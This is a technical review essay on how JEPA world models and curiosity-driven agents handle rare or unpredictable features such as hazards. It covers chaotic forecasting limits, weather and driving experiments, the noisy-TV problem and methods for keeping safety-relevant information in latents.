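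To test this, they trained encoders on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using either balanced or unbalanced batches. Each balanced batch drew on 960 classes. Each unbalanced batch drew on only 8 for SimCLR and 2 for VICReg, although every photograph was equally likely to appear over the whole of training. Unbalanced batches lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 11.2 percentage points for SimCLR and 17.7 for VICReg, but accuracy at judging depth hardly changed. The encoders evidently learned less about what a picture shows and more about shape, pose and texture, which still vary within a batch of two classes.

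Pixel reconstruction lost only 0.1 points, so the damage comes from the penalties. Data2vec, which predicts latents but computes no statistics over the batch, lost 0.8 points, which suggests that latent targets are not the cause. The V-JEPA models don't use such penalties either, so they may be less prone to this problem.

A smaller test by Assran and colleagues examined the loss of a single feature more directly. They placed a handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph. The imbalance between digits was mild, with the most common appearing about three times as often as the rarest. Their training method let them set the preferred group sizes. When these sizes were equal, photographs with neighbouring latents showed different digits, and the team concluded that the encoder had discarded the digit. When the sizes matched the digits' true frequencies, the neighbours shared a digit. Comparing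 neighbours gives weaker evidence than a probe, because the encoder might have kept the digit as a small shift in the latent.

Matching the preference to the data also requires some idea of the true frequencies. On ImageNet, which is balanced, a preference for uneven groups lowered later accuracy at recognising species by 19.9 points. These results all come from still photographs, with imbalances far milder than one deer in a million frames, so it is unknown how strongly the effect applies to rare events in video.

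### What the Gaussian guarantee leaves out

Klindt and colleagues' theorem guarantees linear recovery only for Gaussian variables. A hazard that appears in one frame in 10,000 is far from Gaussian, so the guarantee does not cover it.

In simulations with two hidden variables and distributions of varying shape, linear recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian. Under VICReg, recovery fell sharply when the tails were heavier, meaning extreme values were more common. SIGReg tolerated a much wider range of shapes, which is a point in its favour for data with extremes.

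A test with a simulated robot arm was less encouraging. The encoder received pictures of the arm, and the team used a linear fit to recover the angles of its two joints. When the angles followed a Gaussian distribution, the fit explained 95% of their variance. The team then used recordings of a trained controller moving the arm. With pairs of neighbouring frames, the fit explained 71% of the variance of the shoulder angle and essentially none of the wrist's. With frames eight steps apart, it explained 80% for the shoulder and 78% for the wrist. The recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the shape of the distribution is only one possible cause of the poorer fit. The frame interval may be another, since changing it had a large effect.

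A model can lose the guarantee and still represent the feature. For smoothly changing variables, the theory still implies recovery up to a transformation that preserves the order of the values, so a planner could tell high from low. For hazards, a more serious gap is the assumption that the latent has exactly as many components as the world has variables. A street scene almost certainly has more variables than any latent has components, and Klindt and colleagues say that the Gaussian constraint does not determine which variables a smaller latent retains.

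The theorem also suggests a distinction between rare values and rare features. Wind speed varies all the time, so an encoder has reason to represent it, and a hurricane-force wind is an extreme value of something already in the latent. A deer is a separate feature, and ordinary frames give the encoder no reason to represent it. The wind is the safer case, but the networks may still behave badly outside the range they saw in training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 with FourCastNet, a weather model that predicts the full grid of atmospheric variables. When they removed Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data, the model failed to forecast Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed those storms from only one ocean basin, it forecast that basin's strong storms better, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. FourCastNet does not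 use a JEPA's loss, so keeping every variable evidently does not make up for a lack of examples.

### Chaotic hazards: what better measurement can buy

In a chaotic system the present state fixes the future exactly, but two nearly identical states soon move apart. If their initial separation is δ₀, then on average it grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, which gives a forecast horizon of

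$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

An instrument that is a thousand times more accurate divides the initial error δ₀ by 1,000 and extends the horizon by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9 times the Lyapunov time, 1/λ. *Real-time forecasting of chaotic dynamics from sparse data and autoencoders* (2025) gives a λ of about 0.08 for one version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of unstable flame fronts and thin liquid films. Its Lyapunov time is therefore about 12.5 time units, and the thousandfold improvement would extend the horizon by about 86 time units. A second thousandfold improvement would add only another 86.

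In the single-author preprint *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) derives the same logarithmic law for errors inside a learned latent model. The law applies separately to different directions in the latent space. Errors grow exponentially in some directions, grow linearly in others, and level off in the rest, so some parts of a chaotic system can stay predictable much longer than others.

The formula can also overestimate how long forecasts stay accurate. *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (2026) tested forecasts of a 20-variable version of Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere. For about the first Lyapunov time, the error grew much faster than the largest exponent implies.

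A simple example shows how a tiny discarded detail can decide a large event. Take a number between 0 and 1. At each step, double it and drop the whole part, which in binary moves every digit one place to the left. Suppose a dam gate opens whenever the number is at least one half, that is, whenever its first binary digit is 1. The eleventh digit changes the number by less than 0.0005, so an encoder that discards it loses almost nothing of the present picture. Ten steps later that digit is the first one, and it alone decides whether the gate opens. (Here λ is ln 2, so a thousandfold gain in accuracy buys almost exactly ten steps.)

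Training on one-step predictions rewards the encoder for keeping the eleventh digit only if the latent also holds the tenth, because the eleventh becomes the tenth at the next step. The tenth is useful only if the latent also holds the ninth, and so on. If the latent has room for six digits and keeps the six most visible, keeping the eleventh would not improve one-step predictions. The model then forecasts the gate correctly for five steps and can only guess after that. Training on predictions ten steps ahead would directly reward keeping the eleventh digit, but the camera or sensor would still have to measure it.

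### JEPAs on chaotic systems

Few studies have trained a JEPA on a chaotic system. *BiJEPA* (Huang, 2026) used the Lorenz attractor, a textbook example of chaos. The JEPA took 20 steps of a trajectory as input and predicted the latent of the next 20. Its training loss fell to 0.0006, but when a decoder reconstructed the future state from the predicted latent, the mean squared error was 0.0937. A version that also learned to predict the past from the future had almost the same loss, 0.0007, but an error of 0.0249.

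Huang suspects that the ordinary JEPA averaged over "the precise chaotic details", but the short time scale makes this doubtful. The usual Lorenz system has a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9, so over the forecast's 20 steps of 0.01, or 0.2 time units, a small error grows by only about 20% on average. Chaos therefore barely limited the forecast, and the other model's result shows that a more accurate forecast was possible. The test set was also small, with 20 trajectories. The experiment is better evidence that a model can have a low latent loss and still forecast poorly than that JEPAs discard chaotic detail.

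The atmosphere is a more serious test. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a JEPA to forecast the weather three to six weeks ahead, a range at which no one can predict day-to-day detail. They argue against reproducing the whole weather map for the same reason LeCun argues against predicting pixels. Their encoder turns a week of data on 79 variables into a latent, and the predictor advances it one week at a time. They compared the forecasts with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ensemble, which averages 101 runs of a physical model, for 102 starting dates from December 2023 to November 2025. The figures are correlations over land between forecast and observed departures from the normal weather for the season.

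| Forecast | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, JEPA | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.238 | 0.230 |
| Temperature, ECMWF | 0.349 | 0.244 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Precipitation, JEPA | 0.191 | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.150 |
| Precipitation, ECMWF | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.161 |

The JEPA predicted temperature significantly better than the physical model in weeks 5 and 6, using a small fraction of the computation. It was worse on precipitation throughout, but significantly so only in week 3. Temperature depends more than precipitation on slow influences such as the state of the oceans and soil, so this is roughly what one would expect from a model that keeps slow features. But because the comparison is with a physical model, we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from predicting latents.

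A forecast of the average week is often what people need to plan harvests or power supplies, but it may not be what they need to prepare for a flood. The model forecasts total weekly rainfall on a grid with cells about 170 kilometres across at the equator, so the data lose much of what makes a cloudburst dangerous before training begins. The probability forecasts sort weeks into five equally common categories, and because even the wettest category covers one week in five, a model could score well on both the weekly totals and the categories and still miss every flood.

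Dong and Mengaldo partly restore the missing spread with a separate generative network, which takes the predicted latent and draws 50 possible outcomes for each week. These outcomes can show that heavy rain is more likely than usual without specifying where or when it will fall. This works only if the latent retains the conditions that make heavy rain likely, because training the network never changes the encoder. *Generative forecasting with joint probability models* (2025) pursues the same goal by training on the joint distribution of successive states instead of on a single best forecast, but tests this only on synthetic chaotic systems.

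Some extreme events in chaotic systems have visible precursors. Farazmand and Sapsis reported in 2017 that sudden bursts of energy dissipation in a simulated turbulent flow follow a fall in the strength of one large-scale flow pattern. A JEPA tends to keep large, slowly changing patterns, so a latent that omits the small eddies might still support a warning. That depends on the precursor being large and slow, as in this flow, rather than a tiny difference in the eleventh digit of a value.

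A learned model can also misjudge how chaotic a system is, and a planner needs that information to know how long a forecast stays reliable. Wang trained two networks on the same data from a 40-variable version of Lorenz-96. The network with the system's symmetry built into its architecture recovered the Lyapunov exponents well, while the one without it overestimated the largest exponent by a factor of about three. Wang then used each estimate to decide when to take new observations, with the same forecasting model and the same total number of observations in both cases. The forecast error exceeded the tolerance 10% of the time with the accurate estimate and 63% of the time with the inflated one, because the schedule based on the inflated estimate used up the observations too early.

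### A lasting hazard that software treated as a series of brief ones

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how engineering against false alarms can delay the response to a real hazard. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The car's software detected, classified and tracked objects and predicted their paths without using latent prediction, and engineers had written explicit rules for what to do next.

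According to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crossing. It changed her label several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's lane, even though she was in view throughout.

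The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they had added a one-second delay, called action suppression. During the delay, the system held back hard braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. A car at 40 miles an hour covers about 18 metres in that second. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid the collision. The operator had been looking away from the road and began to steer only about 0.02 seconds before the impact.

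The suppression rule was reasonable because most sudden alarms in such a system probably were false. But like an average training loss, it reflected how often alarms were wrong more than what would happen when one was right. Uber's software had detected an object in the car's path and then delayed acting on it. The NTSB's investigators could find the delay in the design and the data logs, and Uber removed the rule after the crash. If an encoder had dropped Herzberg from the latent, there would have been no alarm to suppress, and removing a later rule would not have restored the lost information.

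## How does this compare with the noisy-TV problem?

A JEPA's loss encourages the encoder to leave out what the model cannot predict. Curious agents have the opposite problem, because they seek out what they cannot predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem because such an agent may stop in front of a television showing static and never leave.

### How a random screen traps a curious agent

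An agent that learns from rewards makes little progress when rewards are rare. In a large maze, for example, it may earn nothing until it reaches the exit, and random wandering may never take it there. Curiosity methods add a second reward for exploring. In the simplest version, the agent has a world model and earns that model's prediction error at every step. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use the reward

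$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here x_t is the observation, a_t is the action, φ turns an observation into features, and f is the model's prediction of the next features. Training lowers the model's error while the agent learns to go where the error is high. In a familiar place the model predicts well, so the reward fades and the agent moves on.

This fails when the prediction error can't be reduced. For example, suppose an agent can visit either a room or a screen. The room always looks the same, and the model's squared error there starts at 1 and halves with each visit. The screen shows 0 or 1, decided by a new coin toss each time. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way, so its squared error is always 0.25.

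| Visit | Reward in the room | Reward at the screen | Room total | Screen total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 25.00 |

From the fourth visit on, the screen gives more reward than the room. The agent eventually stays at the screen permanently, although its model has nothing left to learn there. Adding rooms only delays this, because each room can give at most 2 in total, while the screen's total reward has no limit.

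Some methods reward the agent with the negative log probability of the outcome instead of the squared error. Even with a perfect model, the agent then receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or a partly hidden scene can have the same effect even when the world is not truly random.

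### From Schmidhuber to a maze with a television

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that the noisy-TV trap soon became apparent in random environments. Another of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers proposed rewarding a fall in the error instead of the error itself.

Burda and colleagues ran agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Many of the agents learned to score points, although their reward didn't include points. They also tended to avoid dying. The reward had no term for harm, but death sent the agent back to the start of the game, which its model could already predict, so dying earned it little reward.

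The team did not see the noisy-TV problem in these games, so they built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started far from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

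They tried two versions of φ. Random features are the output of a network with fixed random weights. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to infer the agent's action, a method that Pathak and colleagues had applied to curiosity in 2017. With the television present, agents learned far more slowly with both versions, though some eventually reached the goal consistently despite it.

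### Four sources of prediction error

Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, listed four reasons why a model's prediction may be wrong:

- the model has seen too few similar examples, which is epistemic uncertainty;
- the outcome is random, which is aleatoric uncertainty;
- the model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task;
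- training has failed to find the best predictor that the model could represent.

Prediction error is a good reason to explore only when it comes from a lack of examples. The coin-flip screen produces error because it is random, and an encoder that has dropped a traffic light does so by leaving the predictor without information it needs. The reward doesn't distinguish between these three causes.

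Random network distillation (RND) avoids predicting the future. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the same observation. The numbers depend only on that observation, so the randomness of the next one doesn't matter. The second network's error is high mainly for observations unlike those the agent has seen before. With this error used as a reward alongside the game's own, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are very hard to find.

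In one recorded episode, many spikes in the RND reward came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. A novelty signal can therefore point to hazards if they are unusual and visible. But every frame of static also differs from all earlier frames, so a reward for unfamiliar images can still lead an agent to the television.

### Repairs and where they fail

Inverse-dynamics features filter out static that the agent cannot affect, because it doesn't help infer the agent's action. This fails when the agent has a remote control, because the change of channel shows which action the agent took. The features then retain information about the picture, and the next picture is still unpredictable. These features can also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect, as Burda and colleagues warned and Rakelly's traffic-light example showed.

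Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. Their network predicts both the next observation ŝ and a variance σ̂², and for a single number its loss and the agent's reward are

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2, \qquad r = (s-\hat s)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2$$

where λ and η are weights. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. For the coin-flip screen that is 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In simulated grids of four and six rooms with a television, agents with this reward explored widely, while agents that earned the raw error did not.

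The variance estimate in the formula tracks the average error whatever its cause, so it may also rise in a room that the model is learning slowly. The agent would then lose its reward for learning there. The estimate also takes time to become accurate, and until then the agent is still rewarded for watching the screen.

Schmidhuber's other idea is to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in the model's prediction error. Even a coin toss produces such a fall under an obvious measure, which compares the error on the latest observation before and after training on it. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the coin shows 1, and training moves the prediction to 0.55. The error on that toss has dropped from 0.5 to 0.45, although the next toss is no easier to predict.

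Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by training a second network, g, to predict how large the error of the previous version of the world model would be. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t$$

where o_t is the observation, MSE_t is the current model's mean squared error, and g predicts the logarithm of the earlier one. At the coin-flip screen both terms settle at log 0.25, so the reward is zero. In a room where each update halves the error, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Under certain assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information.

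They tested the method in several environments. In one, an agent drove a car in a valley and had to explore the possible combinations of position and speed. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
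|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus aleatoric estimate | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Agents using inverse-dynamics features lost most of their coverage, as expected from the remote-control argument. Another repair is disagreement, in which the agent trains several models and is rewarded by the variance of their predictions. This reward disappears at the coin-flip screen once every model predicts 0.5, but training several models takes more computation. Learning progress's lead over disagreement under noise is uncertain because its standard deviation was 14.6 points over five runs. Without noise, learning progress explored less than disagreement did.

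In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 possible states, the learning-progress agent visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still produced a random photograph. It outperformed the other methods in both cases. In the same maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) also subtract a baseline from the error. Their critic is a small network that learns to predict how much error will remain at each place once the world model has finished learning, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that prediction. They tested it on a 30-by-30 grid, where each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's average error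 on the left half.

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the pixel pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step improvement did worse than random movement, perhaps partly because each coin toss keeps producing a small reward. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. The critic learned quickly, coming within 5% of the true noise level on the random cells by step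 400.

Bhaskara and Wang describe their grid as deliberately minimal and have not tested the method in richer environments. Their score counts only the learnable cells, so ignoring the random half could only help, much as in Huang's test of a JEPA with a "Noisy TV" distractor. The critic's baseline also includes any error that the model is too small or too poorly trained to remove. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, but the agent therefore receives no reward for studying a learnable hazard that is too complex for its model.

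### What neither signal measures

A curiosity reward encourages unpredictability and a JEPA's loss penalises it, but neither measures whether the unpredictable thing matters. The table shows this for an agent that chooses between two actions and gets a reward of 1 for the right one. The values are calculated, and the JEPA column assumes a latent component with variance 1 that tracks the feature by itself.

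| Feature | Long-run curiosity reward | Error added to a JEPA | Gain from seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that shows coin tosses | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic light that changes at random in each frame | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Poster on a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign that shows which of two roads is closed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The screen and the traffic light produce the same curiosity reward and add the same error to a JEPA, so no rule based on these numbers alone can keep the light and drop the screen. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) makes a similar point after experiments on a toy system. It suggests treating predictable components as signal and unpredictable ones as noise, as a JEPA partly does. But it warns that in realistic problems the noise may be what we want to study.

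Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define a quantity that does depend on what matters. Let V* be the total reward that an ideal agent can expect from its present state s_t, given everything it has observed so far, h_t. The value of its information is then

$$V_I = V^*(s_t, h_t) - V^*(s_t, h_0)$$

where h_0 stands for what it knew at the start. After an hour of static, the agent has observed more but can't earn more, so V_I is zero. If it searches part of a maze and finds nothing, V_I is positive because it can now concentrate on the rest. This definition concerns what an agent has learned about its world, not what an encoder keeps from a single frame, but a similar test would separate the traffic light from the screen. The difficulty is that it requires knowing the rewards, which a JEPA trained by itself does not receive.

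Curiosity methods reward surprise, but some researchers have penalised it instead. Lidayan and colleagues explain that this helps where unpredictable places tend to be dangerous. In a safe environment, however, it can make an agent stare at a wall. Whether unpredictability is good, bad or irrelevant depends on the environment, so no fixed rule for or against it will suit every environment.

Repairing curiosity by subtracting the aleatoric uncertainty does not change this, because the reward for watching the random traffic light falls to zero, just as it does for the screen. The harm to a curious agent is limited because the part that chooses actions usually has its own access to the observation. In the agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, for example, the prediction model and the policy network share no parameters, so an agent that gets no curiosity reward for watching the light can still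 learn to stop at red. A planner that uses a JEPA has no such separate access to the observation.

The two failures also differ in how easily engineers notice them. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the agent rewarded with its own prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps, and a simple plot of its position would show this. In Pendharkar's experiment, only a probe for the relevant bit revealed that the latent had lost it. Engineers have to suspect that a feature is missing before they can train such a probe.

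An agent stuck at a television may also leave it, as some did in the maze, because it can still earn the reward at the goal. A JEPA's loss gives it no comparable incentive to recover a dropped feature.

### Curiosity in a learned latent space

Some agents combine the two lines of research by computing their curiosity reward from latents. In *BYOL-Explore* (2022), the reward is the error in predicting the latent of a future observation. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) describes a recurrent network that summarises past observations and actions, and a predictor that uses this summary and the next action to predict the next latent. As in V-JEPA 2, the target comes from a moving-average copy of the encoder. BYOL-Explore did better than humans on Atari games that are hard to explore.

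In principle, such an agent should be immune to the coin-flip screen. If the encoder gives both pictures the same latent, the predictor can forecast that latent exactly, and the reward falls from 0.25 to zero. But Jarrett and colleagues list the method as not robust even to noise independent of the agent's state and actions. The pressure to drop noise evidently does not always remove enough of it. One possible reason is that the agent works against the encoder. Any trace of the screen left in the latent still earns reward, so the agent returns to the screen and fills the training data with static.

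Their fix gives the predictor an additional input z, which a separate network infers after the outcome is known. For example, suppose a player bets that a die will show 6 and loses. Nobody could have predicted this, but afterwards the player can infer that the die showed some other number, which explains the loss. A player who didn't know the rules could not explain the result even in hindsight, and would still have something to learn.

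The reward therefore includes the error that remains when the predictor knows z:

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

where x stands for the agent's representation of the state. A further term keeps z independent of the present state and action. Without it, z could simply copy the whole outcome, and the error would always be zero. At the coin-flip screen, z records the toss and the reward disappears. In an unfamiliar room, z cannot carry the appearance of the room, because that depends on where the agent is, so the room still pays until the model has learned it.

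This z resembles the extra variable that LeCun gives the JEPA's predictor at a fork in the road. In both cases, the representation can keep an unpredictable outcome while the extra variable accounts for it. Jarrett and colleagues report that their method outperformed *BYOL-Explore* on hard Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. On Montezuma's Revenge, their method also matched *BYOL-Explore* without sticky actions.

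Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, offer further evidence that an agent can ignore a television even when its encoder doesn't discard the picture. They built their agents on DreamerV2, a world model whose latents must also reconstruct the image, and rewarded disagreement among several predictors of the next latent. On three grid-world tasks with a television, the two methods based solely on disagreement kept succeeding, while methods without it almost never succeeded. The reconstruction objective trains the latent to retain the picture on the screen, but watching it earns little reward once the predictors agree.

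Relying on the encoder to drop the screen is riskier because the encoder would also drop a hazard that looks random. If it drops a warning lamp that behaves exactly like the screen, the agent gets no extra reward for visiting the place where the lamp flashes, and its planner can't use the lamp either. Burda and colleagues identified part of this problem in 2018, when they wrote that features should contain all the important information, since otherwise an agent may get no reward for exploring something relevant. The problem could also reinforce itself. An agent that doesn't visit the lamp collects few examples of what happens after it flashes, and those examples might have trained the encoder to keep it.

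### Why latent surprise cannot reveal a dropped feature

Engineers might hope to use prediction error as an alarm, so that a hazard the model did not expect would at least produce a high error. In a JEPA the error is the distance between the predicted latent ẑ and the actual latent z:

$$s = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert$$

Suppose a child steps into the road and the encoder gives the scene the same latent z with or without the child. Then the score s is also the same. It can rise only if the child affects something that the encoder keeps, such as a car that brakes. Reconstruction error would still rise slightly, as it did for the deer in the previous section.

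*Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Jaiswal, 2026) used s to search for difficult situations in 1,322 five-second recordings of real driving. The input was the positions, speeds, headings and types of up to 21 road users, not video. The model predicted the latent of the second half of each recording from the first half. Jaiswal counted a recording as complex if it had any of 18 labels, such as an unprotected turn or a nearby pedestrian, and 43.6% of the recordings did.

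Average precision measures how well a score ranks the complex recordings above the others. It was 0.512 for the trained model and 0.489 for an untrained encoder with random weights, compared with 0.436 expected by chance. Training accounts for 0.023 of the 0.076 gain over chance. Among each model's highest-scoring 5% of recordings, 65% were complex for the untrained encoder and 56% for the trained model, a difference Jaiswal attributes to sampling variance. The model had also trained on about 80% of the recordings, so this was not a test on unseen driving.

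Stopping at a traffic light with no car ahead had the highest average score of the 58 labels, at 2.01. A pedestrian on a crosswalk near the car also scored high, at 1.83. But "near multiple pedestrians" was among the three lowest, at 1.52, about the same as standing still in traffic. A low score could mean either that the future was easy to predict or that the latent omits the people in it. The pedestrians may have been walking predictably along the pavement, and the training loss included a small term for predicting everyone's position, which encourages the encoder to retain them. Even if the latent is complete, a low score means only that the pedestrians were predictable, and a driver should still slow down for them.

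Jaiswal also trained a version without the moving average. Its encoder collapsed, and the difference between the highest and lowest average scores fell from 0.602 to 0.014. This is the extreme case of the problem, since the prediction error is never high when the encoder discards all information about its input.

A lower surprise score can also be ambiguous. In a follow-up, *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) treats low average surprise in unfamiliar cities as a sign of a better model. With the same number of recordings, training on two datasets from different cities instead of one lowered the average from 0.273 to 0.228. The model may well have learned to predict unfamiliar traffic better. But each model's surprise is measured in its own latent space, so an encoder that kept less information about the traffic could also have produced a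 lower score. Jaiswal acknowledges that the study relies on this proxy and does not test planning or detection directly.

Other scores based on latents can work better than prediction error. *GURU* (2026) trained a JEPA on simulated readings from a small nuclear reactor in normal operation, then added faults in the temperature sensors, heat removal and power. Of four ways to score the same latents, distance to the nearest normal example best balanced detecting faults against avoiding false alarms, ahead of two versions of prediction error. This score can detect a fault that is predictable but unusual, which prediction error may miss. However, if the encoder produces the same latent with or without a fault, none of the four scores would change.

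## How can a model keep unpredictable features that matter?

A JEPA's prediction loss does not train the encoder to keep an isolated random hazard, so engineers have to add something that does. They can add information about several possible futures, rewards, the agent's actions, a related feature, or the image itself.

| What engineers add | What it can rescue | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
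| Several futures | Outcomes that an average would hide | Anything the encoder has dropped | More computation during planning |
| Rewards | Features that change which action pays | Hazards absent from the labelled examples | Labels, and a latent tied to one task |
| Actions | Whatever the agent moves | Hazards that move by themselves | Worse planning on some undisturbed tasks |
| A related feature | Hazards with a visible partner | Isolated hazards | Other features may disappear |
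| Image detail | Anything that changes enough of the image | Small or brief objects | Capacity, and sensitivity to the background |

### Several futures instead of one average

Suppose an oncoming car usually stays in its lane but occasionally swerves 3.5 metres sideways into ours. A predictor trained with squared error forecasts the average of the two outcomes. The planner treats any position beyond 2 metres as a collision and assigns it a penalty of 100,000, compared with 5 for braking. The table gives the calculated penalty for driving on under three forecasts: the average position, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, and the two outcomes kept separate.

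| Chance of a swerve | Average position | Cost from the average | Cost from the Gaussian | Cost from separate outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 m | 0 | 5,800 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 m | 0 | under 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0035 m | 0 | practically 0 | 100 |

Braking is the better choice in every row, but a planner given only the average never brakes. Although the Gaussian helps when swerves are common, when they are rare it describes a car that wobbles slightly within its own lane, again leaving out the collision.

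VJEPA, the model that Huang tested on a "Noisy TV" system, replaces the single forecast with a probability distribution over future latents. A planner can draw samples from the distribution or compute a range of likely outcomes. How much this helps with rare hazards depends on the number of samples and on the distribution's shape, as the table shows. If an outcome has probability 0.001, a planner that draws 50 samples has a 5% chance of including it, and needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance. LeCun's discrete variable z avoids this problem if one of its values represents the swerve, because the planner can try every value, however unlikely.

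Huang's extension, BJEPA, multiplies the learned forecast by a prior, a separate distribution that expresses a goal or a physical constraint:

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \propto p_{\text{dynamics}}(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)\; p_{\text{prior}}(z_{t+1})$$

When both distributions are Gaussian, the mean of their product lies closer to the mean of the narrower one. Suppose the learned dynamics place a car 3.5 metres from the centre of its lane, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The prior is centred on the middle of the lane, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The product has a mean of 0.7 metres, and the probability that the car is more than 2 metres out falls from 93% to 0.2%. So a prior that describes ordinary traffic can hide a hazard that the learned model forecast correctly. A prior that only excludes the impossible, such as a car passing through a wall, is safer.

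### Why a better predictor cannot restore a dropped feature

Let C be the hazard, Z the latent, and Ẑ anything that the predictor computes from Z. Information theory then guarantees that

$$I(C;\hat Z) \le I(C;Z)$$

If the encoder gives a road the same latent with and without ice, the right-hand side is zero, and neither a forecast nor any value of LeCun's z can distinguish the two roads. A predicted distribution can still convey the overall risk. If 1% of the roads that share this latent are icy, the predictor can assign a 1% probability to a skid, and the planner can slow down on all of them, but not on the icy ones alone.

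*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) sorts earlier work in reinforcement learning into categories that include self-predictive representations, which must support predicting the next latent, and observation-predictive representations, which must support predicting the next observation. A model that predicts a full distribution over latents is still self-predictive, so its targets contain only information the encoder kept.

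Changing the loss might, however, change what the encoder keeps. As calculated earlier, squared error is lower for two components with error variances of 0.45 each than for a pair with 0.01 and 0.99, although the uneven pair carries more information about the future. A loss that lets the predictor output a separate variance for each component reverses this ranking. For Gaussian errors, and leaving out a constant, that loss is half the sum of the logarithms of the variances, or −1.15 bits for the even pair and −3.33 bits for the uneven one. Training with this loss would therefore not discourage the encoder from keeping a random light that makes other features predictable.

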